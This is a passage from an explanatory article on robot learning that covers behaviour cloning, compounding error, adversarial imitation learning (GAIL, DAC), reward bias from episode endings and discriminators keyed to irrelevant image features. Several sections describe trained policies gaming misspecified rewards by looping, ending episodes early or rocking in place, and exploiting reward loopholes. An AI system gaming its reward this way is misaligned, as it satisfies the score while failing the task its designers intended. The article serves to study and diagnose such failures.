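# Self-supervised learning and adversarial imitation learning in robotics: how reward design and training data shape a policy's behaviour

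## How robot policies are trained, and where training leaves behaviour undetermined

In robot learning, a robot acquires its movements through training, without a programmer specifying each motion. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to what its motors do. Engineers choose the body, the data and the source of feedback, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters. In self-supervised learning, the feedback comes from the data or the robot's own sensors, without human labels. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, scores how closely the robot's behaviour resembles recorded demonstrations, and that score serves as the reward. With either method, engineers don't have to describe a motion in a formula. Neither method determines what the robot will do in every situation, and much of the surprising behaviour of trained robots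 starts in the situations that training leaves undetermined.

### A walking robot as an example

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot, the ANYmal, to follow commands such as walking forward at 0.5 metres per second, and published the full reward in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the whole physical situation at one instant, including things the robot cannot sense directly, such as the friction under its feet. The policy receives only part of it: the body's velocities, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, the previous action, the command, and 108 measurements of the terrain around the body. It outputs an action fifty times a second. Here the action is a target angle for each joint, which a conventional controller converts into motor torque.

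Here, the reward function scores each time step with a weighted sum of nine terms. The most important term is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap in metres per second between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity. A perfect match gives 1, an error of 0.5 gives 0.37 and an error of 1 gives 0.02. A second term, with half the weight, does the same for turning. Most of the others penalise bouncing, tilting, collisions, high torque or jerky commands, and one rewards longer steps, mainly because they look better.

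Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise the long-run total of these numbers, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 in this set-up. At fifty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 0.61 of its value and a reward five seconds away for 0.08, so consequences ten seconds away hardly affect what the policy learns.

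### Where the training signal comes from

A hand-written reward suits walking because speed is easy to measure, but a formula for a neatly folded shirt is much harder to write. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of a training pipeline for humanoid robots, describes practical locomotion rewards in general as weighted sums of heuristic terms.

For such tasks engineers usually turn to demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the common method, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to move the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and the robot's state and actions. The recordings fit the robot's body exactly because that body produced them. They are also expensive, because each hour of data occupies a robot and a person.

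The remaining source is what the data or the robot can supply without human help. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text, which can then be checked against the text itself. Similarly, a model can be trained to predict the next frame of a video, and a gripper's sensors can show whether an attempted grasp succeeded. This approach is attractive because it can use large amounts of data. Potter notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) from the internet, but that no comparable public stock of robot data exists.

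### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning. Training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of a state s and the demonstrator's action a. It needs no reward or trial and error.

Its weakness is that the dataset contains the states the demonstrator reached, but the policy's own actions determine which states the robot reaches. A slightly misplaced foot tilts the body to an angle that the demonstrator rarely reached. The policy has few examples at that angle, so it makes more mistakes, and the tilt grows.

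Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, measured on the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the demonstrator's. With 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10, out of a possible 100.

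The bound grows with the square of the task's length because a longer task raises both the chance of a first error and the number of steps that error can spoil. For example, a policy that errs on average once in a thousand steps makes at least one error in roughly a tenth of hundred-step runs. If everything goes wrong after the first error, those runs lose about half their steps on average. The expected loss across all runs is then about 5 steps, the same order as the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the loss does grow quadratically on some problems.

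The same paper introduced a remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for each state that the policy reaches, those states join the dataset, and training runs again. If the policy errs with probability ε on its own states, and if no single error adds more than u to the cost that the expert would incur from there on, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, that comes to 0.1 instead of 10. (DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T.)

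This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the remedy. The two values of ε measure error on different states, and an error rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach on the policy's own states, which can be more unusual than the demonstrator's. The bound also assumes that the expert can recover from mistakes. A walking robot that stumbles may recover within a few steps, which keeps u small. If it falls and cannot get up, even an expert who takes over loses the rest of the run, so u approaches T and the bound becomes quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without additional assumptions of this sort, no algorithm can improve on quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

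A robot's motor commands are continuous, and a policy almost never matches the expert's exactly, so counting mismatches is of little use. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path avoid the problem. In the stable systems they studied, more complex policies can also avoid it, including those that use action chunking, where the policy predicts several actions at once and executes them before taking in a new observation.

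These are worst cases, and the errors measured on robot tasks are milder. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that compounding error played a significant role only at the smallest data scale, 100 demonstrations, and a modest one otherwise. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that virtually all leading robot policies now use chunking, but that reducing compounding error is only part of the reason it helps. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did as well as one that used chunking. Chunking apparently also helps because it better matches human demonstrators, whose actions follow what they saw a moment earlier.

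### Why training happens mostly in simulation

Trial and error takes more attempts than most robots could withstand. Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps before each of 1,500 policy updates. The total was about 147 million steps, equivalent to 34 days of uninterrupted walking for one robot, and a single graphics processor completed it in under 20 minutes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that every attempt on hardware uses time, energy and often human supervision, and that a failure may break something. There are exceptions. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) used efficient algorithms and a carefully tuned controller to train a real quadruped to walk in 20 minutes.

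A simulator is always somewhat wrong, and a policy trained on one exact friction value may depend on it. Domain randomisation varies such settings during training. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed it every ten seconds and added noise to its sensor readings. A policy then earns a high return only if its way of walking works across the whole range, which ideally includes the friction of the real floor.

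Two surveys differ on how far domain randomisation closes the gap between simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) credits it with reducing every kind of gap. *World Models* (2026) cautions that the settings vary inside a fixed physics engine, whose basic assumptions, such as perfectly rigid contact, may not hold. The ANYmal's performance supports the more cautious view. Its training included errors of up to 10 centimetres in the measured terrain heights, yet the imperfect height map that the real robot built from laser scans still made it less robust, and the team capped its commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second.

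### Two causes of unexpected behaviour

Reward misspecification means that the reward scores some unwanted behaviour as well as, or better than, the wanted one. It can occur even in familiar situations. Under the ANYmal's reward, a robot that stands still when commanded to walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second receives 0.37 for speed and the full 0.5 for not turning. That gives it 0.87 out of a possible 1.5, with almost no penalties for movement. Good walking scores higher, but a clumsy early attempt may not. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) includes a reward term to rule out a policy that stays in one place and collects the rewards for steady feet and smooth motion. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a robot that was supposed to roll but rocked in place when the reward for spinning outweighed the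 rest.

Often the reward does not favour one behaviour over another. Rudin and colleagues did not specify a gait, and their policies always learned to trot, but often with a dragging leg or an odd body height until the team adjusted the reward weights. Better training does not fix a bad reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more.

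Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy is trained in and those it is used in. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, in which two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which of the two emerges depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random numbers at the start of training. For example, two ANYmal policies might walk identically on every floor with friction between 0.5 and 1.25 but differently on ice. The reward function could have scored walking on ice, but training never applied it there.

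More data closes such a gap only if it contains the relevant variation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes this point about robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. If each task in the dataset has its own scene, a policy can rely on the scene and ignore the instruction, and more recordings of the same kind do not remove that shortcut.

In most failures under distribution shift, the robot loses competence and slips, freezes or flails. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate both with a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, an expert partner visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down, which was a failure of competence. When they instead introduced a partner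 that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle but followed the partner from one penalty to the next, although the penalties were among its inputs. The reward was correct throughout, but following the partner and visiting the spheres in order had earned the same score in training. The definition of goal misgeneralisation concerns only behaviour and does not require that the network represent a goal or want anything.

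The distinction affects how a policy should be repaired. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that improving a policy's general competence can make goal misgeneralisation worse, since the policy then advances the wrong goal more effectively. Broader training did help in one of the simpler experiments by Shah and colleagues, a grid game with apples to collect and shields against monsters. Agents trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, switched to apples.

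### Telling the causes apart

An observer with access to the robot or its simulator can start by recreating the training conditions and logging the real objective, say metres walked in the commanded direction, separately from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this kind of separate logging to check for reward hacking, where a policy exploits a loophole in the reward. If the fault appears under the training conditions and the reward is high, the reward is misspecified. If the reward is low, the policy probably hasn't learned the task. A fault that appears only in the new setting suggests distribution shift, and changing one condition at a time (friction, then slope, then lighting) can show which one causes it.

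The next step is to check whether the failure is a competent one. Shah and colleagues look for skills that visibly survive in the new setting and for a non-trivial task at which the behaviour would be nearly optimal. A robot that walks steadily to the wrong place may pass this test, but one that slides about on ice fails it. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these failures, so for robot arms, *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) scores the execution of a grasp separately from the choice of object. A clean grasp of the wrong object is then recorded as a good grasp and a wrong choice. An observer who has only a video of an accident can't run any of these checks, and the cause may remain undetermined.

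Eight cases follow. The first uses simulated bodies to test how the form of an adversarial reward changes what a policy learns. The second uses imitation from camera images to test what happens when the discriminator judges by the wrong feature. The next two, a quadruped trained on 4.5 seconds of dog motion and a backflip copied from a hand-carried robot, test how much of a policy's behaviour a scant demonstration can determine. Three more cover unlabelled motion data, grasps that robot arms label themselves and a planner built on unlabelled video, and they test what a policy can learn without human labels. The last case, a humanoid that fell and injured a man in February 2026, tests how far these distinctions help to explain an accident.

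## Adversarial imitation on simulated bodies: how the form of the reward changes what is learned

A cloned policy performs poorly when its own small errors carry it into states missing from the demonstrations. Adversarial imitation learning lets the policy act during training, and compares the states it reaches and the actions it takes there with the demonstrator's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL, and tested it on simulated bodies. In this set-up, the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations, cannot ask the demonstrator for more, and receives no reward from the task itself.

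The older alternative to behaviour cloning was inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal and then trains a policy on it. Many of these algorithms are slow because they repeat a full course of reinforcement learning each time they adjust the candidate reward. The problem also has too many solutions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*). Ho and Ermon proved that searching for a reward and then training on it amounts to the single, simpler problem of finding a policy that takes the same actions in the same states as often as the demonstrator does.

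### Matching the demonstrator's visits

The occupancy measure makes "equally often" exact. For a policy π it is

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is a count of how often the policy π is in state s and takes action a, discounted in the same way as the return. The expected return under any reward function r is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function, so an engineer who can match the demonstrator's occupancy measure does not need to know which reward function the demonstrator was following.

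An exact match is impractical because the demonstrations are a finite sample. A body with continuous joint angles has endlessly many state-action pairs, and nearly all of them are missing from any recording. Exact matching would forbid the policy to enter any of them, merely for lack of data. Ho and Ermon instead minimise a smooth measure of the difference between the two occupancy measures, and they estimate it with a discriminator D(s, a), whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is high for demonstration-like pairs. (Their own formulas use the opposite labelling, with D high for the policy.) The objective is

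min over π, max over D:  E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

E_demo is an average over the demonstrations and E_π an average over the policy's own behaviour. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how strongly training favours randomness. Maximising over D is ordinary classifier training. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D*(s, a) = ρ_demo(s, a) / (ρ_demo(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

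D* is 2/3 for a pair the demonstrator visits twice as often as the policy, and 1/2 for a pair they visit equally often. With this discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they match.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator, which records the resulting state-action pairs (50,000 per round for the larger bodies).
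2. A gradient step adjusts the discriminator, raising D on the demonstrations and lowering it on the new pairs.
3. A reinforcement learning step adjusts the policy, with −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward for each time step.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy's behaviour. The limit matters because the estimates are noisy and the reward keeps changing. At the start of training, D is close to 0 almost everywhere the policy goes. If imitation succeeds, D settles near 1/2 and no longer distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

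### The original experiments

The nine test tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run, with 376 sensor readings and 17 motor commands. Ho and Ermon generated the demonstrations with policies they had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. They could therefore score the imitators on that reward without using it to train them. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average returns for five of the tasks: a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), a single hopping leg, a flat two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a four-legged body (Ant) and the humanoid.

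| Body | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| Reacher | 18 | −5 | −8 | −4 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

With four demonstrations, a policy trained with GAIL hopped as well as the demonstrator, while the cloned policy barely moved. On the Reacher task, cloning did better than GAIL, which with four demonstrations scored below the −43 of random actions. Reaching movements are short, so a cloned policy's errors have little time to compound.

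Demonstrations replaced the work of writing a reward but did not reduce the amount of practice needed. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL used about as much simulated experience as it had taken to train the demonstrators from the true reward. The humanoid needed 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps in all.

The size of the gap also depends on how the experimenters thinned the data. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) repeated the set-up, keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. They note that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete. The table therefore describes what happens when demonstrations are scarce. For the larger bodies, the averages cover 50 runs of what appears to be a single trained policy, so they do not show how often training fails.

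### What matching leaves open

Ho and Ermon rely on a theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, which one can recover as

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′)

In a state that the demonstrator never reaches, this fraction is zero divided by zero, so a policy can take any action there and still match the demonstrator perfectly. For example, if the demonstrator hops without ever falling, a perfect imitator may do anything once it is lying on the ground.

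In practice GAIL constrains the policy more than the formula suggests. An untrained policy enters many states that the demonstrator did not visit, the discriminator gives them low scores, and the policy learns to leave or avoid them. Behaviour cloning has no such phase, which is a large part of why it copes worse with its own errors. However, the policy only learns this for states it reaches during training. If nothing in the simulator ever pushed the body sideways at full speed, the policy has had no practice with that state, and any score the discriminator would give it is extrapolated from other states. A low score for an unfamiliar state also shows only that the demonstrator did not go there. The demonstrator may have avoided the state because it was dangerous, or may never have had occasion to enter it.

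### Paying for time

The theory compares occupancy measures and takes little notice of when an episode, a single run from start to finish, comes to an end. Many simulated tasks stop early, either because the body has fallen or because it has reached its goal. After that point the policy collects nothing, which amounts to a reward of zero for the rest of time. Whether zero is attractive depends on what the other steps pay, and that depends on the formula that turns D into a reward. Three are common:

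| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, so at any given step they favour behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. They differ in their effect on episode length. The first is never negative, so continuing never lowers the total reward, whereas the second is never positive, so continuing never raises it. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that these differences can outweigh the incentive to imitate.

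Their example has three states: state 1, state 2 and a goal that ends the episode. The only move from state 1 is to state 2, and from there the policy can go back to state 1 or on to the goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. Suppose the policy loops once, going 1, 2, 1, 2 and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the policy's, so D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the policy's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so D = 0 for that move.

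Under −log(1 − D), in natural logarithms, these moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With γ = 0.99 the two paths earn

expert:  0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 ≈ 1.78

loop:  0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The loop has a higher return than the expert's path, although the discriminator is perfect and gives the backward step the lowest possible score. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so they give the first two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477. Changing the base scales every reward equally, so it does not change the ranking.) The expert's path would have the higher return if the first move's reward were less than about 2 per cent of the final move's. A discount factor below about 0.73 would have the same effect, but a reward ten steps away would then count for only 4 per cent of its value, which is far too short-sighted for walking.

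Training the discriminator further does not easily solve this. A policy that circles forever still spends half its moves going from 1 to 2, just as the expert does, so D for that move stays at 1/2. Circling then earns 0.69 on every other step, a discounted total of about 35. For finishing to be the better choice, the final move alone would have to earn about 35, which requires D to be within roughly 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. This is reward misspecification, as described in the previous section, even though the engineer never wrote down a goal. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that researchers had already described such looping with hand-written rewards in 1999.

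With log D as the reward, a policy may learn to end episodes early. Suppose a policy imitates a hopping demonstrator perfectly, so that D = 1/2 at every step. Over a thousand steps, it collects a discounted total of about −69. A policy that earned the same reward per step but fell over after 20 steps would collect only about −13. The discriminator will classify the fall as unlike the demonstrations, but the resulting penalty deters falling only if it outweighs the negative rewards the policy avoids by stopping early.

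### How much of the success was imitation?

To isolate the effect of the reward's form, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that output 0.5 for every state and action. The reward −log(1 − D) was then a constant 0.69 per step and contained no information from the demonstrations. A policy trained on it in the Hopper task reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behaviour cloning. Falling ends the episode in this task, so a policy can learn to balance from a constant positive reward alone.

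This casts some doubt on the original results, since GAIL used the same reward, but it does not overturn them. On Hopper, a policy trained on the constant reward reached a third of expert performance and GAIL reached all of it, so the discriminator evidently contributed something. HalfCheetah is stronger evidence, because GAIL matched the demonstrator from four demonstrations even though episodes have a fixed length and a reward for surviving cannot favour any behaviour.

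The same reward, −log(1 − D), failed completely on tasks that should end quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a Kuka industrial arm at a table with three blocks and trained it to touch a given block or push one block next to another. They used 600 demonstrations, recorded by people wearing virtual-reality headsets, without subsampling them. The arm did not reproduce the behaviour. The demonstrations showed people finishing the task, but the arm received reward for staying near the states they had passed through, and more data of the same kind would not have changed that.

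### Two ways to remove the bias

The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, or DAC, is to let the discriminator score the ending as well. When an episode ends, the body enters an artificial terminal state and stays there for ever. The state has a flag set to one and all its other entries set to zero. The algorithm adds it to the demonstrations and to the policy's own recordings, so the discriminator can learn whether reaching it resembles the expert's behaviour. The return from the last step T onwards becomes

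R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ · r(terminal) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the terminal reward counts 99 times as much as the last step's reward. In the three-state example, if D = 1/2 at the terminal state and the other values are unchanged, the expert's path earns about 69.7 and the loop about 69.0, because arriving late loses more reward than the extra step adds. With this change, the Kuka arm learned both tasks from the same human demonstrations.

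DAC also keeps past steps in a buffer and trains both networks on them repeatedly, which cut the required interaction by a factor of about ten on average. The discriminator then compares the demonstrations with a mixture of all the policies that training has produced so far, instead of only the current one. A correction for this exists in theory, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that the algorithm worked well without it.

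Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, proposed the simpler change of using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward and leaving the episode's ending unchanged. This reward can be positive or negative. If it gives R for an expert move and −R for any other, each backward step in a loop cancels the gain from a forward one, so finishing always earns more than looping. But if the reward is R for expert moves and zero for the rest, they calculate that looping can earn more than finishing whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.618.

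One of the small grid worlds used to test the idea had four doors. Opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. Agents opened the red door in 97 per cent of runs with the neutral reward, 93 per cent with log D, 26 per cent with DAC and none with −log(1 − D). DAC did poorly because its terminal state looks the same whichever door the agent has opened. That state carries nearly all the reward, so the single step at the door makes little difference. This seems to be a fault of the implementation more than of the principle, because the discriminator could tell the endings apart if the terminal state recorded which door was open.

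Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a weakness of the neutral reward. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy behaviour, so D is low almost everywhere and nearly every step earns a negative reward. The policy may then learn to end its episodes early, before it has learned to imitate. Jena and colleagues avoid this problem in their argument only because they assume that the policy can already find the moves that earn R. That assumption was fairly safe in their tests, which used short grid tasks, 1,000 demonstrations and three training runs per method. It is less safe for a body that has to balance, because random early behaviour rarely earns a positive reward.

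Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, report results that fit this objection. They compared reward formulas on simulated bodies with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps and on simple video games whose episodes vary in length. The neutral reward did slightly better than GAIL's on the bodies but poorly on the games. They think mostly negative rewards probably led the agents to end their games early. Designers also adjust such rewards by hand for robots. One project trains a quadruped on dog motion with a bounded least-squares score, and a backflip project penalises early termination.

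### Human demonstrations change the ranking

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) examined these choices on a much larger scale. They built one program with more than 50 configurable design decisions and used it to train over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, each with 11 thinned demonstrations. Varying many settings at once guards against the common error of favouring a method that wins only because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the rival methods.

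Their results support the analysis of reward bias. In tasks with variable episode lengths, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the alternatives when the program left out the terminal state, but this advantage disappeared when the program included it. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the bias had accounted for much of the learning, and call explicit terminal states crucial for such tasks. They also found that rescaling the sensor readings to a common range often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and that it could help or harm depending on the body.

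They also found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy helped very little in most tasks, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up learning considerably. The cloned policy performed well at first, but its first updates came from a discriminator that had not yet learned anything, and these quickly erased the advantage.

Orsini and colleagues' advice depended most on the source of the demonstrations. Most imitation research uses demonstrations from trained policies, as Ho and Ermon did, because they are easy to produce and have a known score. Orsini and colleagues had both these and human demonstrations for two tasks, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers a nail. The neutral reward worked best with demonstrations from a trained policy, and −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. Results on the human data also improved when the discriminator was smaller, had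 stronger safeguards against memorising its examples, and used only the states, not the actions.

A survival bonus cannot explain this, because the simulated hand always acted for exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues offer another explanation. People pause to think, and these demonstrators could stop when they judged the task complete, sometimes after more than 200 steps. A policy with a fixed number of steps may be unable to reproduce such a recording. The neutral reward corresponds to a divergence that can become infinite if the policy visits even one state the demonstrator never visits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which corresponds to −log(1 − D), stays finite and so tolerates an imperfect match. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations seem to have failed at the task. The result is still a reason to be cautious about rankings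 based only on synthetic demonstrations, including most of those above.

### Is a discriminator necessary?

Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared three adversarial methods with four others, giving each the same tuning budget. They mainly recommended trying the non-adversarial methods first. Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which replaces the trained discriminator with a fixed similarity function, performed best overall. Its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's average similarity to the demonstrations minus its average similarity to the policy's own recent behaviour. On the simulated hopper, GMMIL scored 1,193, behaviour cloning 1,006 and GAIL 13. On a two-legged walker, GMMIL scored 645, GAIL 281 and behaviour cloning 220. However, GMMIL has to compare every new pair with every stored one, and it needed over 10 gigabytes of memory, ten times as much as the others.

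The comparison was less favourable to GAIL than the equal budgets suggest. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave it the neutral reward instead of its original one and left out DAC's terminal state, which they took to matter mainly for tasks with a goal to reach. Kostrikov and colleagues predicted that this combination would cause early termination on a body that can fall, and a hopper that scores 13 has probably fallen almost at once. The demonstrations supplied about 50,000 pairs (every twentieth of a million recorded steps), compared with only about 200 in four of Ho and Ermon's demonstrations, and plentiful data favours behaviour cloning. The reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak. On the walker it reached only 536 even with the true reward, about half the score of the demonstrations. The results still show that GAIL is easy to get wrong, which matters to anyone choosing a method for a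 real robot.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes continuing work to make GAIL's training more stable. Chirra and colleagues, reviewing earlier benchmarks, judge that adversarial methods often do as well as or better than newer methods that match the situations the demonstrator visits without training the policy against a discriminator. They add that adversarial methods adapt more easily to demonstrations without recorded actions. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) analyses a version that learns a model of the environment. To reach an error of ε, the data it needs grows as 1/ε in deterministic systems and as 1/ε² in random ones, in line with earlier results for behaviour cloning. Cloning fits the expert's policy directly while the adversarial method searches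 over rewards, but this difference gives neither a better rate.

Chirra and colleagues also tried to find a better reward formula automatically. A language model proposed 200 candidates, and the search kept those whose trained policies came closest to the demonstrations. The winner was

r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),  with x = log(ρ_demo / ρ_π)

The new reward is 0.25 at x = 0, where the policy matches the demonstrator, and 0.002 at x = −2, which the paper associates with nearly random behaviour. The second value is less than 1 per cent of the first. GAIL's reward at x = −2 is still 18 per cent of its value at x = 0, so it continues to reward poor behaviour noticeably. In the game used for the search, the new formula raised the normalised return by 12.5 per cent over GAIL. It also performed well on other tasks, although GAIL remained ahead under two of five ways of stabilising the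 discriminator. The new reward is never negative, so it should still encourage policies to prolong episodes. The tests would hardly reveal this, because the simulated bodies had episodes of fixed length and staying alive is usually an advantage in the games.

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) compared behaviour cloning and GAIL in a simulator of a real robot that plays Klask, a table game in which two players push a ball with magnetic pegs. Both methods fell short. Increasing the demonstrations from 80,000 steps to 5 million made the behaviour-cloning policy much better at predicting the expert's actions, but its goal difference stayed the same distance below the expert's. GAIL scored slightly more goals per episode when playing against itself (0.116 versus 0.102), but it steered its peg into the goal more often, which also ends the episode, and otherwise drifted passively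 towards the centre.

Sohm and colleagues then varied only the distance between peg and ball and recorded the discriminator's output, D. The discriminator always rated closer distances as more expert-like, but D moved only between 0.50 and 0.52. The policy therefore received almost the same reward at every distance, much like the reward from the untrained discriminator in the Hopper test. They caution against blaming GAIL itself, because the expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could command up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65 per cent of its steps. The discriminator may have been telling the two apart by speed alone, in which case its score would contain little information about how to play.

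## Imitation from camera images: when the discriminator judges by the wrong feature

Speed alone may have been enough for the discriminator in the Klask experiment, but camera images offer many more cues. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, many of which describe things that don't matter to the task, such as the lighting or the colour of the gripper. If any of these differs systematically between the demonstrations and the robot's own recordings, a classifier can use it to tell the two apart. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) showed that GAIL's discriminators do this in practice, and that their reward then stops tracking how well the robot performs the task.

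The problem grows as the policy improves. Once the policy's behaviour resembles the demonstrations, most of the remaining differences are irrelevant to the task, and further training makes the discriminator rely on them. Image generators trained with a discriminator are less affected by this problem because they control every pixel it receives, whereas a robot's policy cannot change features such as the colour of its gripper.

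### A lamp in the background

Suppose that a lamp is on in 95 per cent of the demonstration images and in 5 per cent of the robot's images, and that the robot cannot reach the switch. A discriminator that uses only the lamp classifies 95 per cent of images correctly. The formula for the best discriminator gives an output of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95 when the lamp is on and 0.05 when it is off. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the robot earns 3.00 for an image with the lamp on and 0.05 for one with the lamp off, an average of 0.20 per step whatever the arm does. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the alternatives. No action does so here, so the expected gradient is zero and each update contains only noise from the lamp.

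A better discriminator would use both the lamp and the task. Let the task be to lift a block, and let the block be in the air in half of the demonstration images and a quarter of the robot's, independently of the lamp. The best possible discriminator then gives these values:

| Image | D, no lamp in view | Reward | D, lamp off | Reward | D, lamp on | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the table | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 2.61 |
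| Block in the air | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 3.66 |

Without the lamp, lifting the block raises the reward by 0.59. With the lamp, 95 per cent of the robot's images show it switched off, and in those images lifting raises the reward by only 0.07. Averaged over all the robot's images, the incentive to lift is about a fifth of what it is without the lamp.

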